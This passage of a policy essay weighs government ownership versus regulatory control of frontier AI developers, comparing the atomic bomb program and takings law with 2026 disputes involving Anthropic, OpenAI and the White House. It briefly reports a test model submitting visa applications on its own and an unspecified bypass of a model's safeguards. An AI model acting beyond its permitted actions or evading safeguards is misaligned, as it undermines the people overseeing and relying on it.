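The main reply is that a government can have authority over a company without owning it. Congress can ban a use of AI regardless of who owns the company. Ownership would give the government more day-to-day control, but much of that control would go to the president and the president's appointees, a much smaller group than "the public". In the dispute that prompted the questions to Altman, the elected government wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, and a private company insisted on more. Altman admitted that he would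 also be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Somin asks progressives whether they want Trump to run the AI industry, and advises them not to create powers they would hate to see their opponents use.

Sanders's commission would limit the number of members from any one party in an attempt to deal with this. That might work for decisions the commission could explain in public. The public also owned the atomic monopoly, but restricted-data rules kept most voters from learning enough to judge how the AEC was running it. A state AI developer would have its own reasons for secrecy, starting with the need to protect its model weights from spies.

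## The case for government control without ownership

The 1946 Act left uranium ore with its private owners and controlled it through licenses. A third group of writers expects the US government to treat AI developers similarly. On this view, a government needs authority over which models developers release, who uses them and for what, and it can have that authority while shareholders keep the company. If so, it matters much less who built the technology, since nobody has to hand over property.

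### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that national security concerns would push Washington to take control of frontier AI step by step, and they thought this had already begun. They call the process soft nationalization and say they are not recommending it. They list thirteen groups of measures, including government oversight, limits on customers and on the use of compute, rules about staff and secrecy, cybersecurity requirements and share purchases. Most groups range from light regulation to nearly full control. They expect the government to choose whatever mix protects national security and is legally and politically feasible.

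In the mildest of Cheng and Katzke's invented scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions. In the harshest, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, so the government buys the startup outright and bans private research of that kind. Cheng and Katzke therefore leave room for a government takeover, at least of a startup.

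They doubt that today's leading developers would be nationalized. Several belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars that have built their plans around AI, and a seizure would meet enormous legal and political resistance. These obstacles are serious in ordinary times, but a government convinced that superintelligence was a year away would probably find the money and pass the laws. The forecast is therefore most reliable before any such scare. Even during one, officials who could already inspect every model and stop its release would have to explain what they would gain by owning the company too.

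The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, arranges the measures in three stages:

- Visibility: developers report on their models, their large computing clusters and any incidents, and let the government test what they build.
- Conditional permission: the government gets access to training runs and a say over some releases, over who may use the riskiest abilities, and over whether a developer may publish its model weights.
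- Operational integration: developers do classified work at secure sites, the government directs some of their capacity, and they get priority access to chips and power.

A takeover becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. The crisis could be a model that nearly everyone recognizes as dangerous, a training run that officials hear about too late, heavy military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Otherwise, the analysis predicts something like the arms industry, in which private companies hold security clearances and put the government's orders first in an emergency. This is close to the project Aschenbrenner imagined, except that the companies stay separate.

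China offers some support for this view. Beijing could take over an AI firm far more easily than Washington could, but The Cairo Review finds that Beijing mostly steers firms through licensing, procurement, party channels and access to compute, partly because a takeover might drive away the researchers. However, a Chinese firm that resists has little hope of winning in court. China's example therefore shows that a government with few legal limits can control AI firms without owning them, but Washington faces more of those limits.

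### The Pentagon dispute and the Defense Production Act

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its exceptions for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the last week of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply the model if it did not back down within a few days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

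The DPA's power to put government orders first includes making a company accept a defense contract it doesn't want. A company that lets down other customers as a result has some protection from their lawsuits. The government can also use the act to demand information, as President Biden did in a 2023 order that made AI developers report the results of their safety tests. (Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

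The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not let the president take over a company. The 1950 version allowed the government to requisition property for defense, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to confiscate the AI companies under the DPA would therefore need a new law.

It is less clear whether Hegseth could have used the act to get Claude without Anthropic's conditions. The government could have argued that it was only asking Anthropic to drop a contract clause for a model that already existed. Anthropic could have pointed to the Commerce Department's rules, which normally let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. A Claude retrained to cooperate with surveillance would arguably be a new product. But the department can override those grounds for refusal, and willfully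 disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

No court had to settle this, because Hegseth chose the supply-chain label. The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

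The dispute gives the third view only partial support. The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to sell on its terms, but it didn't need to, since OpenAI signed a contract within hours. A government can manage without owning any developer as long as several of them compete for its business. In 1946 the US government had no second supplier of plutonium. The government also did not break with Anthropic entirely. The Cairo Review cites reports from early June that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. If one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, the government could no longer simply switch to another, and the case for owning that developer would be stronger.

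### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

Trump's June order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", is at the mild end of the first stage. Under its voluntary 30-day review, federal agencies can run classified tests on a new model but cannot approve or block its launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the day after the order (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

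The same month, the government took two models off the market anyway, using a different law. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide for 19 days, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which describes this as the first use of such controls on an AI model rather than hardware. In January 2025, the Biden administration had written a rule covering some model weights, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply.

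Export controls mainly restrict what is sent to foreign countries, but US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A service with a huge number of users can't easily check everyone's citizenship, which may explain why Anthropic cut off its American customers too.

The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it gave Anthropic no evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Public reports suggested that the warning had come from Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and rents computing to it. The Cairo Review concludes that officials, intelligence agencies, developers and cloud companies improvised the decision together, and that cloud companies may become regulators of a kind. That makes sense, because cloud companies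 can see trouble early and, if necessary, switch off the computers they rent to developers.

Days after the restriction on Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-vetted partners. The government had only requested this. In early August, the leading developers met officials at the White House and came away with another voluntary framework, which the government has kept private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

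These weeks in June are the best evidence for the third view. The government owned no part of Anthropic, yet it withdrew the company's best models everywhere, and ownership probably wouldn't have made this much faster. Less than a month after an order that rejected licensing, the government had already gone beyond seeing what companies were doing to allowing it only on certain conditions.

The controls were a crude tool, though. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says they shocked Europe. Foreign customers learned that an American official could cut off a service they relied on, which gives them a reason to prefer a model whose weights they can download and keep.

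### Government stakes in the companies

Asked in June about Bernie Sanders and the 50% stock tax, Trump said the two of them had "certain things that aren't that far apart" on economics. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, quotes the remark disapprovingly. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

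OpenAI had already proposed in April that AI companies voluntarily give shares to a public fund. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had offered the government about 5% of OpenAI. The stake would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, and the other leading American developers would give up similar shares. Morin (2026) values the OpenAI stake at $42.6 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in March. That is about $125 for each person in the United States. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as in Sanders's bill, each person would get about $6 a year. At that point the plan was still only an offer, and it depended on contributions that the other developers had not offered to make.

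People usually cite Intel as the precedent. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker at $20.47 a share, paying mostly with grants that Intel was already due to receive. *Wind of change*, from the newsletter Better Than Random, reports that the shares were trading at around $120 in 2026, nearly six times as much. The investment did very well, but it gave the government almost no control, because the deal came without a board seat and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

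The U.S. Steel stake is the reverse case, giving the government a veto over a plant closure but no meaningful share of the profits. A stake in an AI developer would likewise give the government control only if the contract included specific rights, and Congress could create the same rights by law without the government owning any shares. The 5% offer is best understood as a way to share the money, and it would do little to let elected officials decide how the models are used.

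### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, signed a voluntary agreement. It is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check that the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Amodei, standing with the other executives, said how to address the risks was "still under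 discussion".

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they own many of the data centers the models run on. Their absence is a considerable gap, given Amazon's part in the Fable 5 affair.

In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

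The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. As of early December, none of the deadlines has passed.

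The accord is a weaker form of control than the government used in June. Even the visibility it provides is mostly for the companies' own directors, since the committees that evaluate the audits belong to their boards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Someone who wanted the state to have firm authority over AI would probably dislike the accord because it moves toward self-regulation.

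### Control without legal limits

Critics of soft nationalization worry that officials can use this kind of power with few legal limits. The 1946 monopoly was severe, but Congress voted for it in public and wrote down what the AEC could do, when it had to report to Congress, and when owners could sue.

OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge in court. It also has strong reasons to agree because it needs the government's help with chips, power, permits and contracts. The customers who had to wait for the model had no say in the decision and no obvious way to find out what officials were worried about.

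Anthropic did have formal designations to challenge, and it won one of its two cases. But the August ruling came about six months after Hegseth's threat, a long time for a company that replaces its best model several times a year. The finding of retaliation also suggests that officials might use informal power to punish companies. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at the Commerce Department's center for testing AI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent. If the White House can pressure it, test results could be used to reward friendly developers or punish hostile ones.

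This is a good argument for putting the government's powers into a statute, such as the licensing laws that members of Congress have proposed. It is a much weaker argument for ownership, because a president who wanted to punish a state-owned developer could replace its managers, with no outside shareholders to sue over it. Supporters of the present arrangement can also argue that it was quick, and that Congress will write better rules once officials have some experience. They may be right, but officials gained experience in June, and the government responded in September with a voluntary accord.

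### Profits and discretion

People who favor public ownership object that soft nationalization leaves nearly all the wealth with the owners. Under Altman's offer, private shareholders and OpenAI's foundation would keep about 95% of the company. Government control over releases doesn't spread that wealth, and may increase it, because an approved company has an advantage over rivals without approval. Congress could tax the profits in the ordinary way without owning any shares. It might not do so, but nationalizing the companies would also require it to pass a law.

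The companies' discretion is harder to deal with. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and has its own internal standards. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may conduct them. Still, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, fairly asks who audits the auditors. Financial auditing had the same weakness, because companies choose and pay the firms that check their books. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those firms, with power to punish them. AI auditors have no such board under the accord.

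Even with better auditors, a government that did not own the developer would depend on it to explain what its models can do and which risks it has noticed. Ownership would give officials the right to see everything, but they would still need people who understood it. The AEC, for example, owned the buildings at Hanford but relied on General Electric to tell it how the reactors were running.

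## How much of the bomb was public and how much of AI is private

Roughly speaking, the government made the atomic bomb and private firms made frontier AI. This is the basis for the argument that the state kept its own bomb but would have to seize AI. But private companies did most of the practical work on the bomb, using science that foreign researchers had published, and governments paid for much of the research that led to AI. The two cases differ most in who paid to turn that research into something that worked at full scale, which was the government for the bomb and private firms for AI.

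### The bomb's foreign and private sources

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them, and published the finding within weeks. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch published an explanation in February 1939. *Use of Canadian Uranium in the World's First Atomic Bombs* (Edwards, 1998) reprints a passage from an official history that quotes a February New York Times editorial on "the release of enormous amounts of energy". In April a group in Paris reported that splitting uranium atoms gave off enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

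The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission results secret. Hatz cites a study that found Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best, though he probably helped prepare the way for later censorship. By the time American journals began holding back fission papers in 1940, anyone with access to a university library could read the basic physics.

US government money came later and started small. A federal committee on uranium provided $6,000 for the first chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation, a private philanthropy, gave more than $1 million for a giant cyclotron at Berkeley.

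The uranium came almost entirely from private mines. Of what the project had received by the start of 1947, 72% came from the Belgian Congo, 14% from the Colorado Plateau and 9% from Canada, according to figures from the Army's own history quoted in Wagner's *Canada and the Atomic Bomb*. A Belgian company, Union Minière, had shipped 1,200 tons of rich Congo ore to New York, where it sat largely forgotten in a Staten Island warehouse. In August 1942 a dealer applied to the State Department for a license to export the ore for refining. Someone there thought the Army might be interested, and the Army bought it.

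Two other governments contributed. British scientists worked out in 1940 how to make a bomb from enriched uranium, and British teams joined the work at Los Alamos after Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. Canada hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal, where Canadian, British and French scientists designed what became the first working reactor outside the United States, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012). But Canada's part was modest. C. J. Mackenzie, head of Canada's National Research Council, said after the war that the Americans might have managed a bomb without Canadian uranium.

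### How the government came to hold title

The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told Congress that its program probably relied on private contractors more than any other federal program did. Union Carbide ran the production plants and laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and would run a new plant in Kentucky.

The chemical company DuPont built Hanford and was its first operator, but owned little of the result. Its engineers reviewed the science in November 1942 and thought regular plutonium production by 1945 was unlikely. The company took the job anyway. According to the OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history, the government would cover any losses and own all the patents, and DuPont's fee would be one dollar. Critics had called the firm a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, and its leaders wanted to avoid that charge again. The government paid all the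 costs of the $350 million plant, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*. When the war ended, DuPont asked to leave, and General Electric replaced it.

DuPont supplied engineering skill that the government lacked, while the government took the financial risk and got the plant. The plant stood on formerly private land. The Army had made several thousand people leave their homes and farms to clear the sites for Hanford and Oak Ridge, and had paid them for the land.

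The government had to negotiate more over inventions, as the Manhattan District (1946) described in a secret history of its patent work. Many early research contracts had a "long-form" clause, which let the contractor patent and own its inventions but gave the government a license for military purposes. A "short-form" clause let a government official decide who got the rights. In the summer of 1942, Roosevelt ordered that the government control as much of the project as possible through patents. Officials then got contractors with the long form to accept the short form, retroactive to the start of each contract.

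For later contracts, the terms depended on the kind of work:

- A firm that only supplied its usual products, or built equipment to the government's design, did not have to hand over any inventions. Officials thought it would be unfair to claim improvements that the firm would have made in its ordinary business.
- A firm that adapted its products, or used its own expertise to build and run a plant, gave up title to its inventions. It kept at least the sole license to use them outside atomic energy.
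- A firm that needed a lot of the project's secret knowledge kept at least a nonexclusive license outside atomic energy.
- A laboratory doing basic research had no guaranteed rights at all.

General Electric held out for a while to keep title to any invention that was not important to the project, and some of its production contracts still had a clause allowing this at the end of 1946. A few engineers in the field copied the clause into other contracts because they thought it was standard. The lawyers were still correcting the contracts when the AEC took over. By then they had logged about 5,600 inventions and were handling 2,424 contracts and subcontracts.

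Private firms and foreign scientists did much of the work but gained little claim to the result. The government bargained for this outcome, with the advantage of being the only customer in the middle of a war. If officials had kept the long form, Congress would have had to deal with many more private patents in 1946.

### Eldorado, the company Canada took

In one case a government did take an atomic business from its owners. Gilbert LaBine, a Canadian prospector, found pitchblende, an ore of radium and uranium, on the shore of Great Bear Lake in 1930. His company, Eldorado Gold Mines, mined the ore and built a refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, to produce radium for treating cancer. Uranium was a by-product with few buyers. *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962) describes the business as small and unprofitable for as long as it was privately owned, and the mine closed in 1940.

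In March 1942 the Americans ordered 60 tons of uranium oxide, enough to reopen the mine, and they soon contracted for another 850. In June the British high commissioner brought two scientists to see Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister. They told him that the first country with an atomic bomb would win the war, and that the Allies needed to prevent competition over the price of uranium. King's diary records that his advisers agreed the government should own the deposit as well as control it. C. D. Howe, the minister responsible for war production, already doubted that such a material should be in private hands. C. J. Mackenzie went to Washington to ask the Americans, and President Roosevelt approved.

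The government took over the company in two steps, which is why histories give different dates. On 15 July 1942, a secret order set aside C$4.9 million to buy enough shares for effective control. A military historian quoted by Wagner says LaBine was quite prepared to follow the government's instructions from then on. In January 1944, a second order took all the shares, at C$1.35 each. Time's *Radium City*, published just after Hiroshima, put the total at more than C$5 million. Shareholders across Canada and the United States complained of highhanded treatment, but officials told them not to ask questions, and the government did not explain its actions until after the bomb had fallen.

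It had another reason, which came out later still. Time's *Suspicions* reports that officials suspected some financial interests of trying to get Eldorado's uranium and sell it for private profit, and of trying to form a cartel with the mine owners in the Congo. An accountant got the power to search the premises of 45 companies and individuals, by force if necessary.

It is hard to say whether the price was fair. The directors agreed that it was, but the company's president had been taking orders from the buyer for a year and a half. The shareholders could not judge, because the government was keeping secret why the uranium was valuable. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan District had contracted for about $5.1 million worth of Eldorado's ore, roughly what the government had paid for the whole company. But that was revenue, not profit. The lake kept flooding the mine, and production fell from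 80,000 pounds of oxide in August 1943 to about 18,000 in December. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited* describes the company as close to bankruptcy before the Allies wanted its uranium, so without the bomb the shares might have been worth very little.

Eldorado is a closer precedent for taking over an AI developer than anything in the 1946 Act. A private firm had found the resource and built the business. The state took every share, and the operation continued with LaBine still working there, though the government later replaced him as president because it thought he managed the company badly. The takeover also shows that a democracy that is frightened enough will expropriate a whole company for a weapon, and may not tell the owners why.

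The comparison has limits. Eldorado depended almost entirely on government orders, so it had few other customers to lose. It was also much smaller than Anthropic. Wagner puts the C$4.9 million of 1942 at C$75.5 million in 2020 money, whereas investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, thousands of times as much. Canada's constitution, unlike the American one, did not guarantee compensation.

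### Public money in AI

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes the boldest claim for AI's public origins. Grogan calls AI "a twentieth-century public research investment" like nuclear physics and the internet, and says the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and public universities substantially funded its early development. The first example is a poor one, because the Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, and DARPA did not exist until 1958.

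After that, Grogan is mostly right. DARPA was the main funder of American AI in the 1960s and 1970s, though most of that money went to programs that followed hand-written rules. Today's models come from another line of research, on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. The Office of Naval Research funded an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the 1950s. The office and a private foundation also helped fund the 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams that popularized backpropagation, the standard method for making those adjustments.

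Other governments and companies were just as important in the next stage. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 and worked there with Canadian public funding. AT&T's Bell Labs developed networks that could read handwritten digits. In 2012 Hinton and two students beat all their rivals at recognizing images, with a network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. They used labeled photographs that researchers at American universities had assembled, partly with federal grants.

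The computing and the data have equally mixed origins. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the Air Force and NASA bought much of the early output of microchips. The internet, which supplied most of the training text, grew out of networks that DARPA and the NSF funded. But Bell Labs invented the transistor, and the World Wide Web came from CERN, a laboratory funded by European governments.

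From 2017 the important steps were mostly private. Eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published the transformer that year, and Google patented it, though its competitors use the design freely. Grogan estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, GPT-3 $4 million to $5 million, GPT-4 $60 million to $100 million, and GPT-4.5, in early 2025, about $500 million. A professor could have paid to train GPT-2 out of an ordinary grant. Training GPT-4.5 cost more than Hanford did, before adjusting for inflation, and private investors and customers paid for it.

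The basic science behind the atomic bomb came from universities in several countries. When the work became too expensive for them, the US government took over, whereas companies took over AI research when universities could no longer afford it.

### The spending compared

The Manhattan Project had spent nearly $2 billion by the end of 1946, which is about $37 billion at today's prices. The American economy was much smaller then, so a project that took the same share of it now would cost around $275 billion. Some public and private sums for AI are easy to set beside that:

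| Spending | Who paid | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1946 | US government | $37 billion in today's dollars |
| DARPA's ten-year program in advanced computing and AI, from 1983 | US government | $3 billion in today's dollars |
| NSF's budget for all fields, one recent year | US government | $9 billion |
| DARPA's budget for all purposes, one recent year | US government | $4 billion |
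| OpenAI's funding round of March 2025 | Private investors | $40 billion |
| Anthropic's computing commitments for the year after its listing | The company | $70 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | The companies | $400 billion |

Civilian federal agencies spent only about $2 billion to $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, depending on what one counts. In 2021 a national commission on AI had urged Congress to raise the figure to $32 billion by 2026, but Congress provided far less. Even if the NSF and DARPA had spent their entire budgets on AI, the total would have been less than a fifth of what Anthropic alone has promised to pay for computing in a year.

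The private figures somewhat overstate spending on AI. The $400 billion also covers other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Grogan also argues that much of the investment has circled back to the investors. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic, which spends heavily on Amazon's chips and cloud services, so Amazon gets money back as revenue while its stake grows in value. Adding the investments to the computing bills therefore counts some dollars twice. Still, private companies did pay to build the data centers.

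Grogan also thinks the developers spent far more than they needed to. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best for under $6 million. That figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, and copying a technology usually costs less than inventing it. Even if the American companies wasted billions, the investment was still private.

Public spending on AI looks more important when judged by its timing instead of its total. A few million dollars for neural networks in the 1980s, when hardly any company wanted them, may have mattered more than a billion today. Nobody has a good way to measure the value of that early money. The totals do show who paid for the things a government would have to take, such as the chips, the buildings and the trained models.

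### Whether early funding gives the state a claim

Grogan moves from AI's public origins to public control, arguing that governments eventually assert authority over the military uses of any technology that changes the balance of power. Grogan presents the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as an example of this happening with AI, though a federal judge has since found one of the two designations unlawful. The argument covers control over strategic uses, not ownership of the companies.

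Grogan says that governments take control of a technology whether it began in public or private hands, and gives telephones and encryption as private examples. If so, it doesn't matter to this argument whether the state funded the early research. But encryption fits the claim poorly. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and to promote a chip that would let it decode private calls. Few people wanted the chip, and by 2000 officials had loosened most of the export rules.

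The law gives the government a small claim at most. Since 1980, the Bayh-Dole Act has let universities and companies keep title to inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a license to use each invention for its own purposes. It can also make the owner license the invention to other firms in a few situations, such as an unmet public health need, but no agency did so in the law's first forty years. These terms resemble the long-form clause that Roosevelt's officials dropped in 1942.

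They also apply only to inventions made under a federal grant or contract. They don't cover a model that a company trains years later with its own money, even if it relies on every federally funded paper since the perceptron. The government couldn't use old patents instead, because patents last about twenty years. A patent on a method from 1986 would have expired long before anyone trained GPT-2. Most of the research was never patented, because the grants paid for scientists to publish it for everyone to use.

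The public can have a moral claim to AI's gains even if patent law gives it none. Taxpayers supported neural networks when the field looked like a dead end, and it seems unfair that investors who arrived after the risk had fallen keep nearly all of the gains. This argument is narrower and better than the appeal to humanity's collective knowledge, because one can at least name the agencies and the grants.

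Public funding of early AI research still falls well short of a claim to own the companies. Governments paid for open research and got it, and they didn't ask for a share of whatever people later built with it. If early support did create a right of ownership, Canada would have a good claim to part of OpenAI and Google, because it funded early AI research. Demanding a share now would change the terms after investors had put in their money. The wartime government also changed terms after the fact, but it negotiated the changes with contractors whose work it was paying for.

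Early public funding is a better reason to tax AI profits and spend some of the money on the next generation of open research. It also weakens the claim that developers owe the public nothing because they built the technology alone.

The government can set stricter terms in future contracts. In March 2026 Grogan reported that officials were preparing procurement rules requiring AI vendors to grant the government an irrevocable license for any lawful use of their models. A company that agreed would still own its model but could no longer withdraw it over a dispute like Anthropic's, and it would presumably charge more for giving up that right.

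## What the law would require the government to pay

The government does not own frontier AI, so it would have to acquire the technology from its owners. The Fifth Amendment requires that a taking be for "public use" and that the owners receive just compensation. Public use is easy to show. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a redevelopment plan led by private firms, so judges would almost certainly accept national defense. The harder issues are who can order a takeover, which measures short of one count as a taking, and how much the owners would get.

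### Why the president would need Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power five years earlier. Truman had not used the Defense Production Act's requisition power, which had not yet lapsed, because his officials thought the procedure was too slow for the crisis.

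A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would probably lose in the same way, and quickly, since the steel companies got their mills back in less than two months.

If Congress authorized the taking, the owners would be in a much weaker position. Courts will not normally block a lawful taking if the owner can sue the government for compensation afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out an order against a federal pesticide law for this reason in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Shareholders in a nationalized developer would therefore lose their company at once and might spend years arguing over the price. The 1946 Act worked this way, though it required the government to pay half of a disputed sum immediately.

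### Acquiring the shares outright

If the government takes the shares themselves, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. The most useful modern precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a federal program from the 1930s that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, in one year almost half, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers might get some money back when the government sold the raisins. The Court saw no reason to give personal property, such as a crop, less protection than land, and shares are personal property too.

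The government would owe the company's market value on the day of the taking, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The owners' hopes for the company would raise that amount only to the extent that buyers already shared them, so a founder who believes the company will be worth ten times as much in 2030 would get the same price per share as everyone else.

### Restrictions that leave the owners in place

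Soft nationalization is much cheaper, because a government that restricts what a company does with its property often owes nothing. Courts use two tests to decide when a restriction goes far enough to be a taking.

Under the total-loss rule, the government must pay if it removes all economically beneficial use of a property. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1992 in the case of a man who had bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina shortly before the state banned building on them. In the same case, it said that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that a new regulation might make their property worthless. In 1979 it had refused to compensate dealers in eagle feathers when Congress banned the sale of feathers they already owned.

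Courts judge everything else by a test named after the Penn Central railroad, which wanted to build an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. New York City refused permission, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1978. Judges weigh how much value the owner lost, how far the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action, which usually means whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary regulation.

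Judges compare the loss with the owner's whole property, including its future use. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would recover its value. So Anthropic would have had a weak claim over the 19 days that export controls kept its Fable 5 model off the market.

Even a permanent ban might cost the government nothing. During the Second World War, officials closed the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for mining copper and other metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines itself. A closer case comes from the nuclear industry. In the early 1970s, federal officials encouraged the company Allied-General to build a plant in South Carolina to recover plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. The company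 had spent more than $200 million when President Carter, worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, stopped the program. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in 1988, holding that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

AI developers could reply that their industry grew up with hardly any regulation, so their investors had no warning. That argument is getting weaker because the developers' executives now tell Congress that the technology is dangerous and ask for rules. The law therefore makes it far cheaper for a government to forbid frontier AI than to take it over, and a government that wants to use the models itself must expect to pay for them.

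### Model weights as trade secrets

Suppose the government left the shares alone and demanded a copy of the weights. To know what it would owe, a court would first have to decide what kind of property weights are. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why developers rely mainly on trade secrecy:

- Copyright protects what people write, whereas a mathematical training process produces the weights.
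- A patent must describe a specific invention and cannot cover an abstract idea such as a new algorithm. Most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in an application.
- A trade secret can be almost any valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, but the protection ends once the information is public.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit before it could sell its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to use the data to assess rival products and to publish some of it. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so disclosure destroys the property even if the owner can still use the information.

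Monsanto won on only some of its data, because the outcome depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted it. The law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, so using or publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 the law allowed the agency to share what companies submitted. A company that knew this and still submitted its data to get permission to sell had no claim.

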